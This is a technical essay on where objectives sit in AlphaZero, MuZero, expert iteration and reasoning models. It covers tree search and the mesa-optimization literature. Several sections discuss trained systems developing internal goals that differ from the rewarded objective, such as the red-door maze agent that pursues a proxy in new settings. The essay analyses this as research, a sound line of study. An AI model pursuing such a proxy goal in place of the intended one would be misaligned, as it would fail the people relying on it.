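# Where the objective sits in AlphaZero, expert iteration and self-taught reasoning models

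## What policies, search and objectives are

AlphaZero is DeepMind's game-playing program. Before each move it explores many possible continuations, using a neural network to estimate which moves are promising and who is ahead. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, through reinforcement learning (training that makes rewarded outputs more likely), to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. On a hard mathematics problem, the model often tries one approach in this chain, drops it and tries another.

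Both kinds of system look ahead in some sense, and both produce output that seems aimed at something, such as a win or a correct solution. It is less obvious which part of the system contains the aim. AlphaZero has a rule that scores finished games, a learned estimate of that score, a learned tendency to favour certain moves, and a hand-written search program. A reasoning model has no hand-written search, and the program that graded its answers in training is normally absent when somebody uses the model. If the trained network itself contains an aim, nobody programmed it, and it may differ from the one training rewarded.

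### Four systems

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which combines a single network with a tree search. The network outputs move probabilities and an estimate of the game's result, and the search uses both. AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing itself with no knowledge beyond the rules, and it lost none of 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess engine.

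*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced expert iteration the same year and applied it to the board game Hex. A fast "apprentice" network learns to imitate a slow "expert", usually a tree search, and the improved apprentice then guides the expert's next searches.

Self-taught reasoning applies a similar loop to language models. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model write out its reasoning on thousands of questions, kept the reasoning that ended in the correct answer, and trained the model on it. The trained model scored 72.5% on a test of commonsense questions, compared with 73.0% for a model thirty times larger.

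Reasoning models reached the public with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a first version of the model that DeepSeek rewarded only for correct answers and a fixed format. The paper reports that this version learned to write longer responses, check its own steps and explore alternatives, while its accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

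People treat AlphaZero, expert iteration and self-taught reasoning as precedents for reasoning models partly because later methods drew on earlier ones. Zelikman and colleagues name expert iteration as an inspiration, and they show that keeping only the correct solutions approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which is close to the reward DeepSeek used. The other reason is that the game-playing systems are easier to analyze. A person wrote AlphaZero's search, so anyone can read how it ranks moves, whereas a reasoning model learns any search it carries out.

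The analogy is loose in places. Zelikman and colleagues point out that their "expert", the check against the answer key, never improves, and that they don't train a separate value estimate. Outsiders did not know at first how OpenAI had built o1. The researcher Sasha Rush listed AlphaZero-style search as one of four possible ingredients, while the Interconnects newsletter article *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* argues that it wasn't one.

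### A game with two moves and two replies

A game small enough to write out in full can illustrate the basic terms. White picks move A or B, Black picks reply 1 or 2, and the game ends.

| White's move | Black's reply | Result for White |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +1 (win) |
| A | 2 | −1 (loss) |
| B | 1 | 0 (draw) |
| B | 2 | +1 (win) |

The last column is the *terminal reward*, the score that the rules give at the end. AlphaZero trains on the same three numbers.

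A *policy* is a function that gives a probability to each available move. For example, White's policy might give A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3. When a search starts from these probabilities, they are called its *prior*.

The *value function* gives the mean reward from a position if play follows a given policy. If Black flips a coin, A is worth 0 to White and B is worth 0.5, so the starting position is worth 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. If Black always finds the better reply, A is worth −1 and B is worth 0, so the starting position is worth −0.7. The starting position's value differs only because Black plays differently. A *value network* learns to estimate these values. Chess programs need such estimates because a search cannot follow most lines to the end of the game, so it has to stop partway and estimate the value of the position it has reached.

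*Decision-time search* compares continuations before acting, without changing the network's weights. In this game, it can check every continuation. Black's best reply leaves White with −1 after A and 0 after B, so the search picks B, although the policy favoured A. AlphaZero's search samples continuations instead of listing them all, and returns the *visit distribution*, which is the share of simulations that went to each move. Here, that might be 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B.

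*Distillation* trains a network to reproduce the output of a slower process. Here it adjusts the policy until its probabilities approach 0.1 and 0.9. AlphaZero measures the gap by cross-entropy, −Σ π(a) log p(a), where π is the visit distribution and p is the policy. With natural logarithms, the old policy's cross-entropy is 1.12, and the minimum, 0.33, is reached when the two distributions match. The network then gives B a probability of 0.9 without examining any replies. This is *amortized search*, in which the search is done once, during training, and its computation is spread over every later move.

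The term "amortized" comes from statistics. *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) defines it for a family of problems, each of which asks for the y that minimizes some objective f(y; x) in a situation x. A *fully amortized* model maps x straight to a solution without accessing f, while a *semi-amortized* model does access f, typically over several rounds of improvement. In one of Amos's examples, a trained network takes 0.4 milliseconds over a batch of problems that would take 8 seconds to solve from scratch. Most policies in reinforcement learning are fully amortized.

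Suppose the scoring changes so that A2 counts as a draw and B1 as a loss. A new search finds that A is worth 0 and B is worth −1, and it switches to A at once. The distilled network keeps favoring B until someone retrains it, because its only input is the position. The search uses the objective every time it runs, while the policy reflects only the objective that was used when it was trained.

The policy may still contain objectives. Amos's definition concerns what a model can query from outside, not what the network computes between input and output. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, raises the open question of whether training a network to output solutions sometimes produces a process inside it that solves the problem directly.

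### What counts as an optimizer

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) provides the standard vocabulary for that question. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a space of options, such as outputs or plans, for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". The exhaustive search in the small game is an optimizer because it lists A and B and ranks them by a stored scoring rule. Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, is also one because it searches among possible network weights for ones that score well on a training criterion.

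A bottle cap is not an optimizer under this definition. It reliably holds water in the bottle, but it does not compare alternatives or contain a standard for comparing them, and its designer did the searching. So if a thing's behavior makes some quantity large, that is no evidence that the thing optimizes for that quantity. Hubinger and colleagues say that neural networks that classify images are, in general, not optimizers either.

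Training is a search over a network's weights, and it can produce a network that is itself an optimizer. The training process is the *base optimizer*, and the criterion it uses to select the weights is the *base objective*. If the resulting network also searches over options and scores them, it is a *mesa-optimizer* (mesa is meant as the opposite of meta, below instead of above), and the standard it uses is its *mesa-objective*. The mesa-objective is whatever standard happened to give good results in training, not one that a programmer specified.

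A system's *behavioral objective* is the objective an observer would infer from its behavior alone. Formally, it is the reward function that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover by working backward from behavior to rewards. Even a brick has one, if a reward function that gives 1 for doing what a brick does counts as an objective.

Hubinger and colleagues use a maze example to show how the base objective and the behavioral objective can differ. An agent trains in mazes where every door is red. The base objective gives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and in these mazes, rewarding the agent for reaching anything red would be equivalent. Then the agent enters a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. If it reliably goes to the blue doors, it has generalized as its designers intended. If it navigates just as competently to the red objects,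 its behavioral objective is to reach red things, a *proxy* that matched the base objective only in training.

Whether that second agent has a mesa-objective depends on how it chooses its actions. If it plans routes and scores each by whether it ends at something red, then reaching red things is its mesa-objective. It has no mesa-objective if it only has learned reflexes that turn it toward red. In either case, the base objective doesn't directly affect what the agent does after training.

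Hubinger offered a real example in an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level, clearly behaved as if it were trying to win. He guessed that it consisted mostly of heuristics and had no very coherent internal objective.

### Where an objective might sit

In systems like AlphaZero and DeepSeek-R1 there are five places to look.

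- The terminal reward is the only one that people write down as the goal: the result under the rules of chess, or a grader's verdict on a final answer. It shapes training throughout. At the moment of choice it matters only if something consults it, for instance when a search reaches the end of a game.
- The value network supplies the numbers that a search uses when the end of the game is out of reach. A search that maximizes those numbers is maximizing a learned estimate of the reward, errors included.
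- The policy outputs probabilities and no scores. Any objective in it would have to lie in the computation that produces those probabilities, or else exist only in an observer's description of its behavior.
- The search rule is the procedure that turns scores into a choice, such as "take the move whose worst reply is least bad". It contains the act of maximizing, and in AlphaZero people wrote it.
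- Text written at run time can state a goal, list options and judge them. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* notes that one pass through a language model has a fixed length, which makes a powerful search inside it hard to build. But each pass can read the words that earlier passes wrote, so a search could in principle run across many of them.

An objective could sit in several of these places at once, and the copies need not agree.

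### The dispute over the definition

Demski, in *Selection vs Control*, objects that the 2019 definition, under which an objective requires internal search, covers only one of two things that people call optimization. *Selection* means trying many options and keeping the best, while *control* means steering along the only path available, as a thermostat or a heat-seeking missile does. A missile that has a simple model of where its target is and computes its course from a formula would fail the 2019 test because it doesn't search, even though it represents its target. A chess program also steers a single real game, but it passes because it uses internal search to choose its moves.

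Barnett's *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* describes a network that has learned to walk toward the nearest key in a maze of chests and keys because doing so usually led to reward. The network follows a simple rule and does no search, yet it can fail in the same way as the red-door agent. Barnett also doubts that humans, the usual example of mesa-optimizers, fit the definition, since most of what people do doesn't involve explicitly scoring options. One of the 2019 paper's authors replied that he was happy to drop the claim that agents are well described as optimizers, but wanted to keep the claim that a system's own goals can differ from the reward used to select it.

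*The ground of optimization*, an essay by Alex Flint, relies even less on internal structure. It counts a system as optimizing if the system tends to evolve from a wide range of starting points toward a small set of target configurations, even when something disturbs it on the way.

On AXRP, Hubinger defends the search-based definition by arguing that behavior in training cannot distinguish a network that has an internal objective from one that runs on heuristics, although the two may act very differently in new situations. Estimating which one training will produce therefore requires describing what each looks like inside. This seems a good reason to have a mechanistic category, but a weaker reason to reserve the word "objective" for it. Hubinger and colleagues say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent, unsafe objectives that worry them. The search-based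 sense is still in use, however. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes a mesa-optimizer as a model that itself performs an optimization, for example by planning, instead of memorizing good outputs.

Whether a network counts as an optimizer can depend on the definition. If a chess network distilled from a search wins from a wide range of positions, whatever its opponent replies, but only recognizes patterns and outputs moves, it has no mesa-objective in the 2019 sense. By Flint's standard, the same play could count as optimization, with winning positions as the target. Evidence about whether a network searches internally can therefore settle whether it has a mesa-objective in the 2019 sense, but still leave open whether it will pursue the wrong outcome.

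## How AlphaZero's search chooses a move

AlphaZero took its search almost unchanged from AlphaGo Zero, a Go-only program that DeepMind had published two months earlier. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017) describes the procedure in full. It is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations by following one line of play at a time. Each line is called a *simulation*, and during training AlphaZero ran 800 of them before every move.

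### What the network supplies

The network takes a position as input. For chess, the input is the current board and the seven before it, along with castling rights, repetitions and move counters. The network returns two outputs.

The first is a probability for each of the 4,672 moves the chess encoding can express. Most of these are illegal in any given position, so the program sets their probabilities to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1, which gives the prior.

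The second output, v, is a number between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win) that estimates the average result for the player whose turn it is. Both outputs come from one pass through the network, without any search.

### One simulation

The program stores a tree of positions. For each legal move from a position in the tree, it stores four numbers: the move's prior P, the number N of simulations that have gone through it, the sum W of the values those simulations returned, and their mean Q = W/N. When a position is added to the tree, N, W and Q start at 0 for each of its moves.

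A simulation starts at the current position. At each position it reaches, it takes the move with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N_total / (1 + N(a))

Here N_total is the number of simulations that have already continued from this position, across all moves, and c is a constant that programmers choose.

Q(a) estimates how good move a is for the player to move, based on the search so far. The rest of the formula is an exploration bonus proportional to the prior, so the search tries the network's preferred moves first. Dividing by 1 + N(a) shrinks the bonus each time the search visits the move, while √N_total makes it grow slowly as visits go to other moves. For example, a move's bonus doubles if the total number of visits quadruples while the move gets none. When a move keeps getting a constant share of the visits, its bonus shrinks toward zero and Q mostly determines its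 score. Silver and colleagues describe the formula as initially favoring moves with a high prior and few visits, and in the long run favoring moves with a high value.

The simulation continues until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The program adds this position, runs the network on it once, stores the priors for its moves and keeps v. If the game is over in that position, the program uses the score given by the rules instead of v.

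The last step is the *backup*. The program goes back along the path, and for each move it adds 1 to N, adds the new value to W and recalculates Q. Because White's gain is Black's loss, the program adds the value with one sign for White's moves and the opposite sign for Black's. Frankston and Howard (2026) write out this sign change in the pseudocode of *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies*.

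The search chooses Black's moves in the tree with the same formula, using Black's values, so the simulated opponent has the same network and search procedure as the player.

### Five simulations by hand

Suppose White has three legal moves, A, B and C, and the program has run the network on the current position and got priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for them. Let c be 1. The values in the last column below are invented and are all from White's point of view.

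| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move taken | Value backed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A | 0.0 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.14 | B | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.17 | B | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 | B | 0.7 |

Before the first simulation, N_total is 0, so every bonus is 0 and the moves tie. The formula has no rule for breaking this tie. In this example, the program takes the move with the highest prior, A. The network evaluates the position after A at 0.2 for White.

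In the second simulation, A again has the highest score, 0.2 + 0.6 × 1/2 = 0.5, so the search selects it. The position after A is already in the tree, so the simulation continues with a reply by Black. That reply leads to a new position, which the network evaluates at 0.0. A's mean falls to (0.2 + 0.0)/2 = 0.1.

Because of that drop, the third simulation goes to B. A now scores 0.1 + 0.6 × 1.41/3 = 0.38, while B scores 0.3 × 1.41 = 0.42 from its bonus alone. The network evaluates the position after B at 0.5, higher than any evaluation from A. The fourth and fifth simulations also go to B, and each evaluates a position further along. B's mean is then (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.7)/3 = 0.5.

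After five evaluations, the visit counts are 2 for A, 3 for B and 0 for C, which gives a visit distribution of 0.4, 0.6 and 0. B now has more visits than A, although the prior favored A over B by two to one.

The search has not examined C, so C's Q of 0 is only a starting value, equivalent to assuming a draw. Its score is 0.1 × √N_total. If the means of A and B stay near 0.2 and 0.5, C gets its first visit after a little over thirty simulations. With a prior of 0.001, C would not be visited until 0.001 × √N_total exceeded 0.5, which takes more than 250,000 simulations. The delay would be the same even if C were checkmate, because the program scores a finished game only when a simulation reaches it. The prior therefore saves time, but when the number of simulations is limited, it also determines which moves the search considers.

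During training, AlphaZero mixes random noise into the priors of the current position, with the noise making up a quarter of the mixture. Any move may then get a visit, and the search can still reject the bad ones.

### From visit counts to a move

When the simulations are finished, the program chooses a move using only the visit counts. It plays move a with probability proportional to N(a)^(1/τ), where N(a) is the move's visit count and τ is a setting called the temperature. If τ is 1, the program in the example plays A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time. As τ approaches 0, the probability that it plays B approaches 100%.

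AlphaGo Zero used a temperature of 1 for the first 30 moves of each training game, to produce varied positions, and a temperature near 0 after that. In matches, AlphaZero always plays the move with the most visits. It then keeps the part of the tree below that move, with its counts, and discards the rest.

AlphaZero chooses a move by its visit count, although the search also has a mean value for every move. A high mean can come from a single mistaken evaluation. To collect many visits, a move has to keep a high score while the search looks at more of the positions that follow it. However, if the search finds a strong reply late, the counts still mostly reflect the earlier simulations.

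AlphaZero's choice of move can change as the search continues. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) shows the search from one position in a game against Stockfish at each power of ten from 100 to a million simulations. The search explored pushing a pawn to c6, but AlphaZero eventually pushed a different pawn to d5.

AlphaZero also differs from older chess programs in using means. The older programs use *minimax*, which values a position by the single best line for both sides, as in the exhaustive search of the two-move game above. With minimax, one badly wrong evaluation can carry up to the current move. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging works better with a neural network, because the network's errors tend to cancel out over a large part of the tree. Strong moves count for more in this average than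 they would under random play. When Black has one strong reply, the selection formula sends most simulations to it, so it contributes most of the average.

### What people wrote and what training produced

The components of the search come from different places, and they change at different times.

| Component | Source | During one search | Between training rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal moves and their results | People | Constant | Constant |
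| Score of a finished game | People | Constant | Constant |
| Selection, backup and choice by visits | People | Constant | Constant |
| Prior P for a given position | Training | Constant | Changes |
| Value estimate v for a given position | Training | Constant | Changes |
| Visit counts N and means Q | The search | Change | Not carried over |

People also chose how to encode the board and the moves, how much noise to add, and when to stop a long game and call it a draw. They did not give AlphaZero piece values, a book of openings or a table of solved endgames, all of which Stockfish had in some form.

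The network's weights are frozen during a search, so the network gives the same v every time it evaluates the same position. Q can still change, because it is a mean over a growing set of positions. For example, Q for move A can fall from 0.2 to 0.1 without any learning, because the search has looked one move further.

Training does change v. It adjusts the network's weights using the results of finished games, and later searches use the new weights. In AlphaGo Zero, a new version of the network replaced the current best one only if it won more than 55% of a 400-game contest between them. AlphaZero dropped the contest and always used the latest weights. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, so v does not change between matches.

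The score of a finished game stays the same throughout. In the opening of a chess game, perhaps none of the 800 simulations reaches a finished game. If so, every number the search compares comes from v. A few moves before checkmate, many simulations may end in a real result. AlphaZero therefore ranks its moves by a mixture of a written rule and a learned estimate, in proportions that vary with the position. This mixture is the source of a dispute over whether the system pursues the win or its own estimate of it.

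### The policy that the visit counts approximate

The selection formula looks like a rule of thumb, and its designers arrived at it by hand. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that it approximately solves a well-defined optimization problem. The problem is to find the policy y that maximizes

Σ y(a) Q(a) − λ · KL(P, y)

The first part is the expected value of choosing a move according to y. The second is a penalty for leaving the prior. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P(a) log(P(a)/y(a)), which is 0 when the two distributions are equal and grows as they separate. The weight λ determines how much the penalty matters:

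λ = c √N / (|A| + N)

where N is the number of simulations from the position and |A| is the number of legal moves. Once N is larger than |A|, the weight falls as the search continues, roughly in proportion to 1/√N. A short search therefore stays close to the prior, and a long one relies more on the values.

As y(a) increases, the objective changes at a rate of Q(a) + λ P(a)/y(a). If y(a) is the share of visits that move a has received, counting one extra visit for every move, this rate is exactly AlphaZero's selection score. So each simulation adds a visit to the move for which a small increase in y(a) would improve the objective fastest.

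At the maximum, no transfer of probability from one move to another helps, which means that all of the scores must be equal. Frankston and Howard derive the solution from this condition. Call the common score α. Then Q(a) + λ P(a)/y(a) = α for every move, and rearranging gives

y(a) = λ P(a) / (α − Q(a))

with α chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. The search pushes toward the same condition, because visiting the highest-scoring move reduces its bonus and brings its score closer to the others.

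In the earlier example, moves A, B and C have priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If their means settle at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4 and λ = 1, the probabilities sum to 1 when α is about 1.33. A then gets 0.6/(1.33 − 0.2) = 0.53, B gets 0.3/(1.33 − 0.5) = 0.36 and C gets 0.1/(1.33 − 0.4) = 0.11. With λ = 0.1, α is about 0.54, and the same formula gives A 0.18, B 0.75 and C 0.07.

| Penalty weight λ | A | B | C | Expected value |
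|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (prior only) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| 0.035 | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.48 |
| 0 (values only) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

With three moves and c = 1, the weight falls to 0.1 after about 94 simulations and 0.035 after 800. It never exceeds 0.29 with these values, so a weight of 1 would need a larger c. Frankston and Howard use a simpler weight, C/√N, where C is a constant. With C = 1, this weight is 1 after one simulation and 0.1 after 100.

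In this solution, two moves with the same value keep the ratio of probabilities they had in the prior, however long the search runs. The search therefore changes the network's preferences only where it finds a difference in value. Every move with a positive prior also keeps a positive probability while λ is positive, because the penalty would be infinite at zero. Frankston and Howard illustrate this with two slot machines that pay out 60% and 40% of the time. The search never abandons the worse machine, but the share of simulations it gives that machine shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

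Visit counts match the exact solution only approximately. Grill and colleagues prove that if the solution stays constant during the search, no move's share of visits differs from its probability in the solution by more than (|A| − 1)/(|A| + N). For a position with |A| = 30 legal moves and N = 800 simulations, that is 29/830, or about 0.035. In a real search, the values change as the tree grows, so the solution changes too and the visit counts lag behind it.

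With very few simulations, the approximation is poor. Five visits spread over 18 possible actions leave at least 13 unvisited, whatever their values. Grill and colleagues measured the effect by replacing visit counts with the exact solution in a scaled-down version of MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that searches with a learned model of its environment instead of the written rules. In the video game *Ms. Pac-Man*, the modified program learned faster and scored much higher than the original when both had 5 simulations per step. The two performed about equally well from 24 simulations on. This is consistent with visit counts approximating the exact solution more closely as the search runs longer.

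Frankston and Howard built on this result with a search that computes the exact solution to the penalized objective at every position in the tree, without using the selection formula. On Connect-4, Dots-and-Boxes and Othello, it trained networks of the same quality in about a third of the time. Most of that speedup comes from sending positions to the network in larger batches, so it is little evidence about whether the exact solution is a better policy. But the experiments show that a program can learn to play well by optimizing the penalized objective directly instead of using AlphaZero's selection rule.

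The formula helps locate the objective because it separates the search's criterion into parts. People wrote the form of the criterion and chose the constant c. The network supplies the prior, as well as the values except where a simulation reached the end of a game. AlphaZero with its search running is therefore an optimizer in the sense of Hubinger and colleagues, but the search compares moves outside the network.

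### Playing strength with and without search

DeepMind tested AlphaZero against the strongest programs of the time. In the first matches, in 2017, it played 100 games each of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. At chess, it won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. At shogi, it won 90 games against Elmo, the world champion program, drew 2 and lost 8. At Go, it won 60 games and lost 40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days.

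These games allowed one minute per move. Silver and colleagues ran longer matches for the 2018 paper, with three hours per game and 15 extra seconds per move. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, lost 6 and drew the rest. It won 91.2% of its shogi games against Elmo and 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero.

AlphaZero searched about 60,000 positions per second in chess, compared with 60 million for Stockfish. It still beat Stockfish with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, and it won 46% of its games against Elmo with a hundredth of Elmo's. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero makes up for searching fewer positions by using its network to focus on the most promising lines. This is consistent with the prior's role in the selection formula, but these matches can't separate the prior's contribution from that of the value estimate.

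The matches also don't show how well the network plays without a search. Silver and colleagues tested this for Go in the AlphaGo Zero paper by entering the network alone in a tournament as a separate player, which always chose the move with the highest prior. Every program had five seconds per move. They reported the results as Elo ratings, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games.

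| Player | Elo rating | Known for |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 | |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | Beat top professionals 60–0 online |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | Beat the European champion in 2015 |
| AlphaGo Zero, network only | 3,055 | |

Removing the search lowers AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating by 2,130 points. Taken literally, the standard Elo formula converts that gap into odds of about 200,000 to 1 in favor of the full program in each game. Nobody could check those odds by playing the games, and the ratings depend on results against players of intermediate strength. But the full program is clearly stronger, since it rates far above AlphaGo Lee and the network alone rates far below it.

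The bare network is still a strong player. It is only 89 Elo points behind AlphaGo Fan, which ran a search on 176 graphics processors and was the first program to beat a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap. By the same Elo formula, the bare network would win a little more than a third of its games against AlphaGo Fan. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016) reports that AlphaGo Fan's own networks, without search, matched the best earlier programs, which simulated thousands of random games.

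The 2,130-point gap reflects both the search procedure and the value estimate, because the network-only player used the prior and ignored v. A player that looked one move ahead and chose the position with the best v would show how much each contributed, but the tournament did not include one. Search also contributed to the bare network's rating, because the network was trained partly to predict the moves that earlier searches had preferred.

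## Whether AlphaZero pursues its reward or its learned value estimate

AI alignment researcher Alex Turner and Gwern Branwen, who writes about machine learning, disagreed about whether AlphaZero pursues real wins or its network's estimate of them. They discussed this in the comments under Turner's 2024 essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*.

### The exchange between Branwen and Turner

Branwen had complained that discussions of reinforcement learning treat policy-gradient methods, which reinforce rewarded actions without any planning, as if they were the whole field. People who deny that trained agents aim at reward, Branwen said, tend to dismiss AlphaZero as an annoying exception. Turner replied that reward is not AlphaZero's target either. His argument runs roughly as follows:

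1. AlphaZero trains an evaluator on the results of games, and its search then scores positions with that evaluator.
2. A system built this way need not optimize the reward directly. It may optimize something that went along with reward in training, "like winning or capturing pieces or something stranger".
3. Reward would be the target if most of the system's optimization power came from searching on the reward itself. In AlphaZero, most of it does not.

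Branwen answered with three claims:

1. Monte Carlo tree search is asymptotically optimal. If it runs long enough, its tree grows into the complete game tree, every line ends in a true result, and the evaluator's errors wash out.
2. The network is only a cache, a store of earlier search results that saves time. Adding a cache to a function does not change what the function computes.
3. The evaluator's estimates come from the reward in the first place, and further search and training correct them toward it.

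Branwen also noted that tree-search programs became known for giving up territory or pieces when ahead, to make the win safer, and for taking big risks when behind. Their reward depended on whether they won, not by how much. This is good evidence that a search can override a rule of thumb like "keep your pieces". It is weaker evidence that the search pursues the reward rather than an estimate of it, because an evaluator that has learned to predict wins would also give no weight to the margin.

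Branwen and Turner disagree largely about which computation to judge the system by. Branwen considers what its search would choose if it kept running, while Turner considers what produces the choice with the amount of search the system actually does. Turner's argument is compatible with the search converging in the limit, and Branwen accepts that the network can misjudge a position.

Turner lists "winning" as something other than the reward, even though the reward in chess is simply 1 for a win. The distinction goes back to his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, which calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. An agent can meet this definition without a search or an internal representation of reward. AlphaZero never has to choose between the reward and the task,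 because the only way to score 1 in the game its search explores is to win. Experiments on game-playing programs therefore can't show whether a program prefers the score to the win, but they can show whether it goes for real wins or for positions that its network merely rates as winning.

The 2022 essay gives little guidance on AlphaZero. Turner noted in September 2023 that it addresses policy-gradient methods without a model of the environment. A reply to it, *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, quotes his main argument that reward chisels cognition into the agent's network and does not express how good an outcome is. That describes a system where reward only changes the weights. AlphaZero also uses reward to choose moves, because when its search reaches the end of a game, it reads the final score. The essay does not consider this second role. The general question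 seems unsettled. *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a forum post that cites Branwen and Turner as the two sides, asks for proofs, or at least experiments, showing which algorithms treat reward as a target.

### What convergence requires

Branwen's premise about convergence is correct, provided the search has unlimited simulations and a true model of the game. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point, that an agent with both could act optimally by searching exhaustively, without any training. The prior does not prevent this, because its weight shrinks as the search continues.

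AlphaZero has the true model of the game because people gave it the rules, but it runs far too few simulations to explore every line of play. If White has 30 legal moves in a chess position and Black has 30 replies to each, there are 900 ways to play the next two moves, more than the 800 simulations AlphaZero ran per move in training. Go has roughly 10^172 possible positions.

Real searches therefore depend on how well a limited number of simulations corrects the network. Suppose the network gives 0.9 to every position after move A, although A loses by force, while move B has a steady mean of 0.2. A simulation of A that reaches the end of the game returns −1, and any other returns 0.9. If a share f of them reach the end, A's mean is

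0.9(1 − f) − f = 0.9 − 1.9f

This falls below 0.2 only when f is more than about 0.37. If we ignore the exploration bonus, over a third of A's simulations must reach the real result before the search favors B. That is realistic near the end of a game but not in the opening.

The search can also correct an error earlier if the network rates later positions more accurately. This may be the usual case in long games. But the search is then using one learned estimate to correct another, without using the written rule directly.

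The comparison with a cache is also inexact. When a value is missing from a cache, the program detects this and computes the value. AlphaZero's network returns an estimate for every position, including positions unlike any in its training, with no indication of which estimates are based on little relevant training data. The comparison works well for positions that resemble ones AlphaZero has searched many times. For other positions, how well it works depends on how the network generalizes.

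### MuZero, which searches a model it has learned

MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, does not satisfy the condition about the true model, because it learns its model. Its network has three parts. One turns the current observation into an internal state, another predicts the next state and the reward from a state and an action, and the third predicts a policy and a value from a state. Training pushes the predicted rewards toward the rewards received, the policy toward the visit distributions of past searches, and the value toward later value estimates. It does not require the internal state to describe what the board or screen would look like.

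MuZero's simulations get even their rewards from the network. With unlimited simulations, its search would converge on the best plan according to the learned model, which is the best plan in the real environment only if the model is right.

To test how far the model can be trusted, He and colleagues trained MuZero on two simple control tasks, Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and a deterministic version of Lunar Lander, and on the video game Breakout. The model predicted rewards accurately over short sequences of actions, but its errors grew as the sequences got longer. The errors were also larger for sequences that MuZero was unlikely to choose, as one would expect of a model trained on MuZero's own play.

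They then tested planning. To isolate the model's contribution, they removed the value network and estimated the value of each new position by random play inside the model. They ran this search once with MuZero's own prior and once with a uniform prior, which favors no action. They call the second version "free search".

| Environment | Search with a uniform prior | Search with MuZero's prior |
|---|---|---|
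| Cart Pole | Works to some degree, far below the true model | Somewhat better than the prior alone |
| Lunar Lander | Fails completely | Somewhat better than the prior alone |
| Breakout | Fails completely | No better than the prior alone |

The prior makes such a difference because it keeps the search near actions MuZero usually takes, where the model is more accurate. He et al. confirmed this in Cart Pole, where simulations that followed the prior had smaller prediction errors than those that did not. A user who only watched MuZero play would therefore not notice the model's inaccuracy on other actions.

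This limits how far Branwen's argument extends. In AlphaZero, a longer search reduces the prior's influence and brings the choice closer to the true result. In MuZero, reducing the prior's influence may lead the search into states where the learned model is wrong, so searching longer may not help. The experiments show that tree search does not converge on the reward in general, but only when it uses a true model. They don't show that MuZero's planning is useless, since they used small tasks and left out the value network, and MuZero matches AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi.

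### Policies and values that contradict each other

Because AlphaZero has the true rules, the remaining question is how accurate its evaluator is. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) measured this in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* by training small versions of AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe, 4×4 tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. These games are small enough to solve, so the researchers could compare the network's value estimates with the true values.

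Tests on every legal position in ordinary tic-tac-toe showed that AlphaZero quickly learned to play optimally, but that its value estimates were often wrong. In about 4% of positions the squared error was above 3, out of a maximum of 4, which is possible only if the network predicts a loss in a won position or a win in a lost one. Errors were largest for positions that AlphaZero had rarely or never visited in training. In some positions the network's policy output chose a winning move while its value output predicted a loss.

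Grupen and colleagues attribute the contradictions to the training objective, which adds the policy's error to the value estimate's error but has no term that makes the two agree. They also say that search masks the problem, which seems right. A tic-tac-toe game lasts at most nine moves, so many of AlphaZero's 25 simulations per move can reach a finished game and use its real score. As expected from Branwen's argument, the search reaches the true result and the program plays the right move even though the evaluator is wrong.

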